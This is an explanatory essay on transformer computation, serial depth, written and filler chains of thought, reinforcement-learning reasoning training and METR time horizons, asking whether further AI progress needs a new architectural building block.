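# Does the next leap in AI capability need a new building block? Thought tokens, activation beacons and the case for architectural change

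## How a transformer computes, and what would count as a new building block

A transformer is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost every leading language model since then descends from it. Researchers have kept adding to it. Thought tokens, for instance, give a model extra steps of computation before it answers, and activation beacons are compressed records that stand in for longer stretches of earlier text. It is unclear whether additions like these are enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across most cognitive tasks, or whether AGI requires a different basic operation to build models from. Part of the disagreement is over what "new building block" means, because attention, the transformer's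 central operation, itself began as an addition to an earlier kind of neural network.

### From text to the next token

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a learned vector (list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The 2017 translation model had two stacks of six layers each, one for reading the source sentence and one for writing the translation. Llama-3-70B, a language model from Meta, has a single stack of 80 layers and 70 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

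Each layer does two jobs. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at other positions and mixes their values accordingly:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, and d_k is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ contains one score for each pair of positions. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, if the scores at the end of "the capital of France is" are 1 for "capital", 2 for "France" and 0 for "is", and we ignore the other words, the weights are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The value vector of "France" then makes up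 two-thirds of what the last position receives. In a language model, each position receives values only from itself and earlier positions, because the model has to predict the later ones.

The layer's other part, the feed-forward network, processes each position separately. In the 2017 version, it expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result to 512 numbers again. Each part of the layer adds its output to its input vector, so later layers can still use earlier results.

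After the top layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, according to Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities, software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. Each run is called a forward pass, and the vectors the layers compute during it are called activations, or hidden states.

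The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. In each layer, the model then computes a query, key and value only for the new token.

### Depth, length and frozen weights

Within one forward pass a model does an enormous amount of work side by side, but only so much in sequence, because no layer can start before the one below it has finished. Serial depth is the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for counting it in operations on pairs of numbers:

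depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the width of the vectors, S the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the formula gives 2,464 steps on a text of 4,096 tokens and 2,624 on a text 32 times as long. The logarithms appear because adding up n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. Longer texts and wider vectors therefore add little depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

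Here is a sum with ten steps. Start from 23, add the sum of its digits, and do the same with each result: 28, 38, 49, 62, 70, 77, 91, 101, 103, 107. Nobody can work out the fifth addend without the fourth total. A model that has to answer in one forward pass must fit all ten steps between its bottom layer and its top one. If each step took up two layers, a model with 32 layers would manage sixteen steps and never a seventeenth. Writing the totals down gets around this, since each written total goes back in at the bottom and has the full stack ahead of it again. (Reasoning written out in this way is a chain of thought.)

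Adding up a plain list of ten numbers would be a worse example, despite looking similar, because a model can add them in pairs, going from ten numbers to five, three, two and one in four rounds. Even with the digit sum, a model could avoid the ten steps by memorising where each of the ninety two-digit numbers ends up. With twenty-digit starting numbers, that table would be far too large to memorise.

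*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a general version of this limit for transformers whose numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Anything such a transformer computes in one pass can also be computed by a circuit of constant depth, made of gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Complexity theorists call the class of problems these circuits can solve TC⁰. Unless TC⁰ contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which few complexity theorists believe, no such transformer can find exact solutions to systems of linear equations once the systems are large enough. As Merrill and Sabharwal admit, the theorem doesn't give the size at which a particular model fails, and it doesn't show that a model will fail on a sum with ten steps.

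They also conjecture that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If they are right, a new building block can remove the depth limit only by giving up some of the parallelism that makes training at massive scale affordable.

Experiments show how little models used to manage without written steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then a list of words whose numbers they had to add up. When they had to answer at once, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large open models of the time, managed at most six additions at 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5, which reasoned in writing first, reached 2,176. In a harder version of the test, the models that answered at once could not multiply even two small matrices. Both failures probably reflect what the models had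 learned to do in a single pass more than the depth limit set by their layers. Plain addition can be done in parallel, as Sinha and colleagues point out, and multiplying two small matrices does not take a long chain of steps.

Later measurements support this. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models without written reasoning on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5, from 2026, correctly answered half the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer half the time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Sheffield and colleagues found that the number of layers in models with published weights has grown only slowly in recent years. If closed models resemble open ones, training has taught them to do more with about the same number of layers. There is a limit to how much a fixed number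 of layers can do, but nobody knows how close current models are to it.

The length of the text sets a different limit. The model compares each new query with every key so far, so a text of n tokens needs on the order of n² comparisons in each layer. Vaswani and colleagues put the work per layer at n² × d for attention, where d is the width of the model's vectors, and at n × d² for the older recurrent layer, which carries a state along the text one token at a time. Attention therefore takes less computation when n is smaller than d. That was usually true for single sentences in 2017, but a text of 128,000 tokens in a model of width 4,096 makes n about 31 times as large as d.

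Memory grows too, in direct proportion to the text. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, each token adds a key and a value in every layer:

2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes, or about 0.5 MB

For Vicuna-7B, a model of exactly that shape, *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025) calculates this as 4.88 GB for 10,000 tokens. The weights of such a model take up about 14 GB, and according to *SqueezeAttention* (2024), the cache outgrows them at around 28,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens the cache needs 67 GB, most of the 80 GB on an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

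Engineers have since cut these figures a good deal by having groups of attention computations share keys and values, or by storing a compressed version. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) lists reductions per layer from 6 times in Mixtral-8x22B to 57 times in DeepSeek-V3. By the figures in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), Llama-3.1-405B, despite its size, needs 66.1 GB for 128,000 tokens, slightly less than the old 7-billion-parameter design, and DeepSeek-V2 needs only 8.8 GB. All of these savings are constant factors, so doubling the text still doubles the memory.

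The remaining limit, which is unrelated to size, is that the weights are fixed after training and no forward pass changes them. Whatever a model picks up from a conversation is stored in the text and the KV cache and is lost with them, unless software saves some of it and feeds it back in later.

### Modification or new building block

A building block is a basic operation, such as attention, from which the rest of an architecture is built. Three questions help distinguish a new building block from a modification.

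1. Could an ordinary transformer of similar cost do the same?
2. Does information flow along a path that did not exist before?
3. Does the change affect what a model can learn, or only what it costs to run and train?

Sharing keys and values clearly does not count as a new building block. It adds no new path, and an ordinary transformer can do the same work with more memory. The benefit is mainly that the model is cheaper to run.

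*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes two directions in which information moves inside a transformer: "up", from one layer to the next, and "right", from a token to later tokens. Nothing moves down, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token that the model has written. Feeding a hidden state back in as the next input opens a "down" path, and serial depth then grows with each step of feedback. If the test is whether a change opens a new path, this one counts as new, even though every layer involved is an ordinary transformer layer. Running a stack of 60 layers twice is harder to classify, because an ordinary model with 120 layers has about the same depth.

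*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much less computation a transformer needs to reach the same error as an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017. The factor was 7.9 at a modest error and 29 at a lower error, which takes more computation to reach. The paper estimates a factor of about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017. The later improvements to the transformer that it tested, such as better activation functions and normalization, gave a combined gain of less than tenfold, which did not grow with scale. This difference matters because a gain that keeps growing with the compute budget eventually determines which models are feasible to train.

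This is the best available test for a new building block, but it has problems. The models in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the figure for 2017 is an extrapolation. A better split of computation between model size and training data also produced gains that depend on scale, even though it involves no new operation. A gain that grows with scale is therefore a reason to suspect a new building block, but not proof of one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier estimated the transformer's advantage as a single factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of algorithmic progress. Measurements at small scale alone would have made the transformer look like one decent improvement among others.

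### Attention, from addition to replacement

How much hangs on the definition becomes clear from attention's own history. In 2014 a typical neural translator, itself a new invention, consisted of two recurrent networks. One read the source sentence and squeezed it into a single vector of fixed length, and the other unpacked that vector into the translation. Long sentences came out badly. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector h_j for every source word j and gave the second network, for each output word i, a weighted sum of them:

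c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

A softmax produces the weights α_ij, much as in the later formula. They called this "an extension" of the existing design and kept the recurrent networks. On English-to-French translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words. The extended model scored 21.50 even when trained on sentences of up to 30 words, higher than the plain network trained on sentences of up to 50.

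Judged by the three questions, attention was a new building block from the start. It opened a direct path from every source word to every output word, and it improved the model's performance on long sentences in a way that a plain recurrent network of the same width, trained the same way on the same data, could not match. Under a stricter definition, which reserves the term for an operation that can support an architecture by itself, attention was an add-on for its first three years. Vaswani and colleagues wrote in 2017 that attention was used with a recurrent network "in all but a few cases", and then removed the recurrent network. They also rescaled the scores and ran several attention computations in parallel, but kept the weighted sum from 2014.

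In a recurrent network, each token's state depends on the state before it, so the chain of steps lengthens with the text. The transformer removed this dependence so that training could process all positions at once, but this also limited the chain to the model's depth. Hidden-state feedback restores some of the dependence, so a path can be new to the transformer but already common in the recurrent language models of 2014.

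Mixed designs are even harder to classify. Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese open model described in *Minima-KV* (2026), has 64 layers, of which only 16 use full attention. The other 48 are Gated DeltaNet layers, a modern recurrent type with a fixed-size state. One can call the model a transformer with most of its attention layers replaced, or a recurrent network with attention added, like the one Bahdanau and colleagues used.

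### What would count as AGI

The other half of the question also needs a definition, and rival definitions disagree about exactly the abilities that architecture affects. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence, each worth 10 percent, and excludes economic value. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it. Several models have followed GPT-5, but under this scoring rule any model that lacks that ability can score at most 90 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this kind of definition requires parity in every ability, so excellence in mathematics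 cannot make up for missing memory.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects several looser definitions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says AGI "should be able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Morris and colleagues require performance at or above human level on a wide range of tasks. The paper rejects all the definitions it collects, partly on the ground that human cognition is not general either, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead.

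A model with frozen weights could meet Morris and colleagues' criteria if it performed well enough on enough tasks, however it acquired its skills. But on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, a model that retains nothing between conversations cannot score above 90 percent, no matter how many thought tokens it uses for each answer.

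## Written chains of thought: a large gain without a new architecture

A model that writes its reasoning down can run its whole stack of layers again after every token. The earlier digit-sum problem starts at 23 and adds the sum of the current total's digits ten times. If every total is a single token and each step takes two layers, a model with 32 layers can read 23 and write 28 in one forward pass. Software then appends 28 to the text. In the next pass, the model reads 28 at the bottom of the stack, adds its digits to get 10, and writes 38. After ten passes it reaches 107.

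Each pass did at most one step. The ten passes gave the model 320 layers in sequence, and the sum needed 20 of them. A sum with a hundred steps only requires a longer text. The method also works for twenty-digit starting numbers, though each total then takes several tokens.

Writing out the steps takes ten passes through the model instead of one, and an error in one step can carry into later ones. If the model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it finishes ten steps correctly about 90 percent of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37 percent of the time.

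Written chains of thought don't need a new path for information. The 2017 translation model already took each word it had written as input before producing the next. A chain of thought uses the same loop to carry intermediate results. The meaningless filler tokens discussed in the next section cannot do this.

### What written steps make possible

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, still places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, the class of constant-depth circuits described earlier. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much written steps add. The answer depends on how fast the number of steps grows with n, the length of the input:

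| Written steps | What transformers can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Adding up a list of numbers |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need very little working memory (about log n) | No known problem where the steps help |
| About n | All regular languages, and at most the context-sensitive ones | Tracking five cups through n shuffles |
| Polynomial in n (n², n³ and so on) | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time | Working out what follows from a list of if-then rules |

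A regular language is a set of texts that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. The cups example illustrates the proof. The model reads the whole list of shuffles and then writes one token per shuffle, giving the order of the cups after that shuffle. It computes each token from the previous order, which it has just read in, and the next shuffle, which attention retrieves from the list. The feed-forward network then looks up the new order in a table. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so the table needs at most 120 × 120 entries, however long the list is.

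Merrill and Sabharwal use the same idea to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer never stores the tape as a whole. It adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's position, then uses attention to find the last symbol written there. With t(n) written steps, this gives:

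TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left half means that whatever a Turing machine can solve in t(n) steps, some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps. The right half limits what the transformer can do, because an ordinary computer can simulate it with memory of about t(n) + log n, storing only the text and recomputing each pass from it. When the model writes only log n tokens, the simulation needs only about log n memory, which is why so few steps add little.

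All of this concerns what happens as n grows. A model can combine shuffles in pairs, much as it can add numbers in pairs, so a thousand shuffles take only ten rounds, and a deep model might handle them in one pass. No known method keeps the number of rounds fixed as the list gets longer, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) says it is widely conjectured that none exists.

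The limits assume that precision grows at most with the logarithm of the number of tokens read and written. That is enough to number every position, which takes 17 bits for 128,000 tokens. The constructions also use an idealized attention that weighs its top-scoring positions equally and ignores the rest. They don't let a position attend to itself, and they need a slightly more general form of normalization than standard models have. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* uses a constant number of bits of precision, but lets the width of the vectors grow with the logarithm of the text's length. With T written steps, its transformers can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

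Expressive power alone, then, gives little reason to add a new building block, since an ordinary transformer can solve any problem in P if it writes enough steps. But it can take a lot of steps. To check whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction takes on the order of n² steps for an input of n tokens, although they suspect that fewer might be enough. For a network described in 10,000 tokens, that is about a hundred million written tokens, and their KV cache would take up about 52 terabytes in the old 7-billion-parameter design from the previous section.

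The other gap is that, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, proving that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Only proofs of what a model can't do also apply to trained models, because training can't teach a model something that no setting of its weights can do.

### From worked examples to reinforcement learning

Chain of thought began as a better way to use existing architectures. Nye and colleagues (2021) and Wei and colleagues (2022) gave language models worked examples that included the intermediate steps, and the models got better at multi-step problems.

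A larger gain came from training models to reason in this way. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on programming questions from Codeforces, a contest site. On the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, its score would have placed it among the country's top 500 students. It also beat people with PhDs on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. OpenAI has since deprecated o1.

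OpenAI didn't publish the details of its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in January 2025, together with its model DeepSeek-R1. For each problem in mathematics or programming, the model writes a group of solutions and software checks the final answers. In the simplest case a right answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then makes the tokens of each solution more or less likely, depending on how it compares with the rest of its group:

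advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Any habit that tends to come before right answers, such as checking a total before going on, becomes more frequent, and nobody has to mark the individual steps.

DeepSeek trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3 without changing its layers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training. The prompt asked for written reasoning from the start, so the gain came from learning to reason better in writing, not just from being allowed to write. DeepSeek-R1, which went through further rounds of training, reached 79.8 percent, level with o1.

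### METR's time horizons

Models soon came close to full marks on exams like these. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, uses a measure without a fixed ceiling. A model's 50 percent time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do them, runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve, which one can write as:

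P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model would succeed 20 percent of the time on tasks four times as long as its horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

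METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, about 5 for GPT-4o, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 121 for OpenAI's o3 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but about every three months for models since the start of 2024.

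By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported results on longer and harder tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold increase every year. (Press accounts such as Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, speak of about a working week, which is rather more than 27 hours.)

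The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error of plausible size shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Part of the apparent speed-up around the time of o1, when reasoning models arrived, probably comes from how time horizons are measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rise from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls largely within this easier range.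 This can't explain the later rise from 1 hour to 27 hours.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to treating 27 hours as more than three days of an employee's work, but it matters less for the question of what caused the improvement.

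### Training or architecture?

Many people infer from this record that training and use, rather than architecture, produced the largest recent gains. DeepSeek-R1 is the best evidence, because anyone can compare its layers with those of DeepSeek-V3, the model it started from. Architecture still helped indirectly, because DeepSeek-V3's compact KV cache greatly reduced the memory needed to run long chains of thought.

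METR's agents, which can reason in writing and use tools over many steps, are improving about three times as fast as the models that Ward and colleagues tested without written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different tasks. But it also suggests that better layers are not behind most of the progress, since immediate answers would probably have kept up better if they were.

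The gains are also largest where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test without external tools that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on, though the data there are limited. Tasks that call for judgment lag behind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier. This pattern fits the training explanation but doesn't rule out serial depth as the cause, since a design with more of it would probably also help most with mathematics and code.

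If reinforcement learning is the cause, the pace might drop once it takes up a large share of the computing budget and can no longer grow so quickly. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January figures, predicted this for 2026 or 2027. The post put the pace at tenfold a year, and it was still tenfold in November 2026.

The weakest part of the inference is the claim that the architecture didn't change, which is partly an assumption because leading laboratories no longer publish their architectures. OpenAI withheld the size and design of GPT-4 in 2023 and didn't describe o1's layers either. For o1 the assumption is fairly safe, because DeepSeek-R1 matched its AIME score within months using a published transformer design. This shows that such results didn't require a new architecture, though o1 may still have used one.

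That argument doesn't cover closed models that no published design has matched. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models measured for METR's latest time horizons, reportedly runs the same layers several times for each token, which would also affect how much of its reasoning people can monitor. If the reports are right, the newest part of METR's trend includes a change of architecture, and we can't tell from the time horizons alone how much of the gain came from that change and how much from better training.

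## Thought tokens that carry no words

A written chain of thought gives a model two things at once. Each written token is another position where the layers can compute, and it also carries an intermediate result back to the bottom of the stack. To see what the extra positions are worth by themselves, some researchers have given models tokens with no reasoning in them. Others have kept the reasoning but hidden it from the user or moved it into invented symbols. People call nearly all of these thought tokens or thinking tokens, although they work differently:

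| Token | What fills the extra positions | Does the model produce them one after another? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking token | One learned symbol after every word | No |
| Pause token | One learned symbol, repeated before the answer | No |
| Filler token | Dots, counting or other irrelevant text | Usually not |
| Hidden thought | A short text after every token, which the user never sees | Yes |
| Abstract token | Symbols from a small invented vocabulary | Yes |

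A model can process thought tokens all at once if they are the same for every question, but these tokens don't carry results from its last layer back to its first. They add parallel computation, not the extra sequential steps that come from generating tokens one after another.

### Why extra width helps with some problems only

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) used puzzles they call 3SUM, where the task is to decide whether any three codes in a list add up to zero if you add each column separately and drop the carries. For example, in the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the last three codes add up to 00.

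Four codes make six pairs, so six dots go after them. In one layer, each dot's position can add the two codes in one pair, which gives 70, 27, 18, 97, 88 and 35. In the next layer, each position checks for a third code that would bring its total to 00. For the position with 35, that code is 75. In a third layer, the position that gives the answer detects a match among the dots. Twelve codes make 66 pairs and need 66 dots, but still only three layers.

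The dots don't help with the digit sum from the earlier sections, which runs from 23 to 28, 38, 49 and so on. If each step takes two layers, every dot can contain 28 after the second layer, but no dot can contain 38 before the fourth. Positions in the same layer all work from the results of the layer below, so a thousand dots give a thousand copies of the same total, and a model with 32 layers still stops after sixteen steps.

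This is consistent with the rule of thumb for serial depth, by which doubling a 4,096-token text with filler tokens adds only about 1 percent to the depth of the 32-layer model.

### Training with pauses

Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling*, put a thinking token after every word. They tested this on a small recurrent network, an LSTM with one hidden layer, not a transformer. The difference matters because each extra token adds a sequential step to a recurrent network's computation.

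But the results were weak. Herel and Mikolov measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. With thinking tokens, perplexity on the sentence "What is the remainder when 8922293 is divided by 263? 18" fell from 16.8 to 13.1. They found this example by looking for the sentences with the largest differences. Over whole datasets, perplexity stayed level on mathematics and rose slightly on three other kinds of text, and adding a second and third thinking token made it worse. Much of the improvement on the example sentence came from predicting the word "remainder", and the model's probability for the right answer, 18, fell slightly.

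Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think Before You Speak*, had more success with transformers of 1 billion and 130 million parameters. Their method, pause training, has three stages:

1. In pretraining, software inserts pause tokens at random places in ordinary web text, until they make up 10 percent of each stretch of 2,048 tokens. The model learns to predict the next token as usual, but training skips the places where the next token is a pause.
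2. In fine-tuning, the later training for a particular task, software adds 10 or 50 pauses after each question. Training ignores the model's output until the last pause and then scores the answer.
3. In use, software adds the same number of pauses and reads the answer from the last one on.

The pause token adds 1,024 parameters to a model with a billion, so any benefit must come from the extra computation or from how the model is trained to use it. Each model trained on 200 billion tokens, but pause tokens made up a tenth of the pause model's total, so it trained on a tenth less real text.

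The billion-parameter model did better with pauses on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where a model answers questions by quoting from a passage, and 8 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, it rose only from 7.5 to 8.5 percent. Extra width would produce this pattern, since finding an answer in a passage means comparing many parts of it at once, while a word problem usually needs several steps in order. But the GSM8k result is weak evidence for this, because the model could barely solve the problems with or without pauses.

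When Goyal and colleagues added pauses only at fine-tuning, about five tasks improved, by smaller amounts, and GSM8k got worse. They suspect that ordinary pretraining makes a model "quick" in a way that later training doesn't easily undo. With pauses only in pretraining, just two tasks showed clear gains, so most of the benefit comes from what the model computes during the pauses when it answers. More pauses aren't always better, since on GSM8k ten worked best and fifty brought the score back to where it was without any.

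The need to pretrain with pauses is the main practical obstacle, because a company can't simply add them to a model it already has.

### What fillers can and cannot compute

Pfau and colleagues used plain dots as thought tokens. They trained a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters on 10 million 3SUM puzzles. With six codes per puzzle, the model learned the task with or without dots. With twelve codes, it reached 100 percent accuracy with dots. Without them it reached 66 percent, which is close to guessing, even though that version trained for five times as many steps.

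The model had to be taught to use the dots. Half of its training examples had dots, and the other half had the sums of the pairs written out. When Pfau and colleagues trained it only on examples with dots, accuracy stayed at about 71 percent, no better than without dots. They also tried written examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning. In eight of nine runs, the model then learned nothing it could apply to the examples with dots. They concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from fillers, and they expected adding whole numbers to be too simple for fillers to help large models.

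Fillers cannot replace written steps in general. By the theorem in the first section, a transformer that reads n tokens can be turned into a circuit with constant depth and a number of gates polynomial in n. Adding n² fillers makes the number of gates polynomial in n + n², which is still polynomial in n, and the depth stays constant. A transformer with fillers therefore stays inside TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved the converse, which had been an open question: with enough fillers, transformers of fixed depth can solve every problem in TC⁰. Their proof states each such problem as a logical formula about positions in the input. For 3SUM the formula is "there are positions i, j and k whose codes add up to zero". The proof assigns one filler to each choice of i, j and k, so twelve codes need 12³ = 1,728 fillers. (The method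 with pairs needs fewer because attention can search for the third code.) Each layer then evaluates one more level of the formula at every filler, using attention to count how many fillers satisfy the level below. The number of layers depends on how deeply the formula is nested, not on the length of the input.

The proof makes the same kind of assumptions about attention and precision as the theorems on written steps. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that the result holds across different types of attention and model widths. With constant precision, however, transformers with fillers reach only AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits cannot compute the majority of their inputs. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as a way to add workspace and repeated layers as the way to add sequential depth.

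Filler tokens can also use a lot of memory. A 3SUM puzzle with 1,000 codes has 499,500 pairs, and with one filler per pair, the KV cache would take up about 262 GB in the old 7-billion-parameter design. But fillers are faster than written steps because the model can process them all in parallel.

### Frontier models that use fillers without training

In the first tests on large models, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) reported no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

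By late 2025, some models had begun to benefit from filler tokens. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer mathematics problems without written reasoning. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the problem raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45 to 51 percent on 907 fairly easy competition problems. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well. On arithmetic with five to seven operations, adding the numbers 1 to 100 raised its accuracy from 47 to 59 percent. Greenblatt found fillers particularly helpful for arithmetic, contrary to what Pfau and colleagues had expected.

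Opus 4.5 solved 91 percent of the same competition problems when it could reason in writing. That was a gain of about 45 percentage points, compared with 6 from fillers.

Other models gained nothing, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B. Fillers lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53 to 32 percent, but stating the problem ten times in the prompt instead raised it to 68 percent. Repeating the problem was generally more reliable than adding fillers, especially for weaker models.

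Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with a count from 1 to 100. These are some of their results, in percent of correct answers without and with the fillers:

| Model | Arithmetic, 5 to 7 operations | Multiplying 4-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 → 91.7 | 65.7 → 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
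| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 → 26.2 | 33.2 → 30.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 100.0 |

The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is the least reliable figure here. Baherwani and colleagues could not themselves insert the fillers into the answers of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and they warn that this may have skewed which answers they counted. GPT-5.5 gets nearly everything right without fillers, so whatever OpenAI changed after GPT-5.2 improved performance on these tasks far more than fillers did for any other model.

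In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested whether two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute anything at the filler positions. They asked the models questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and put dots before the answer. They then took the vector at each layer and dot and applied the model's own final step, which turns vectors into scores for tokens, to see which number scored highest. The first atomic number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer.

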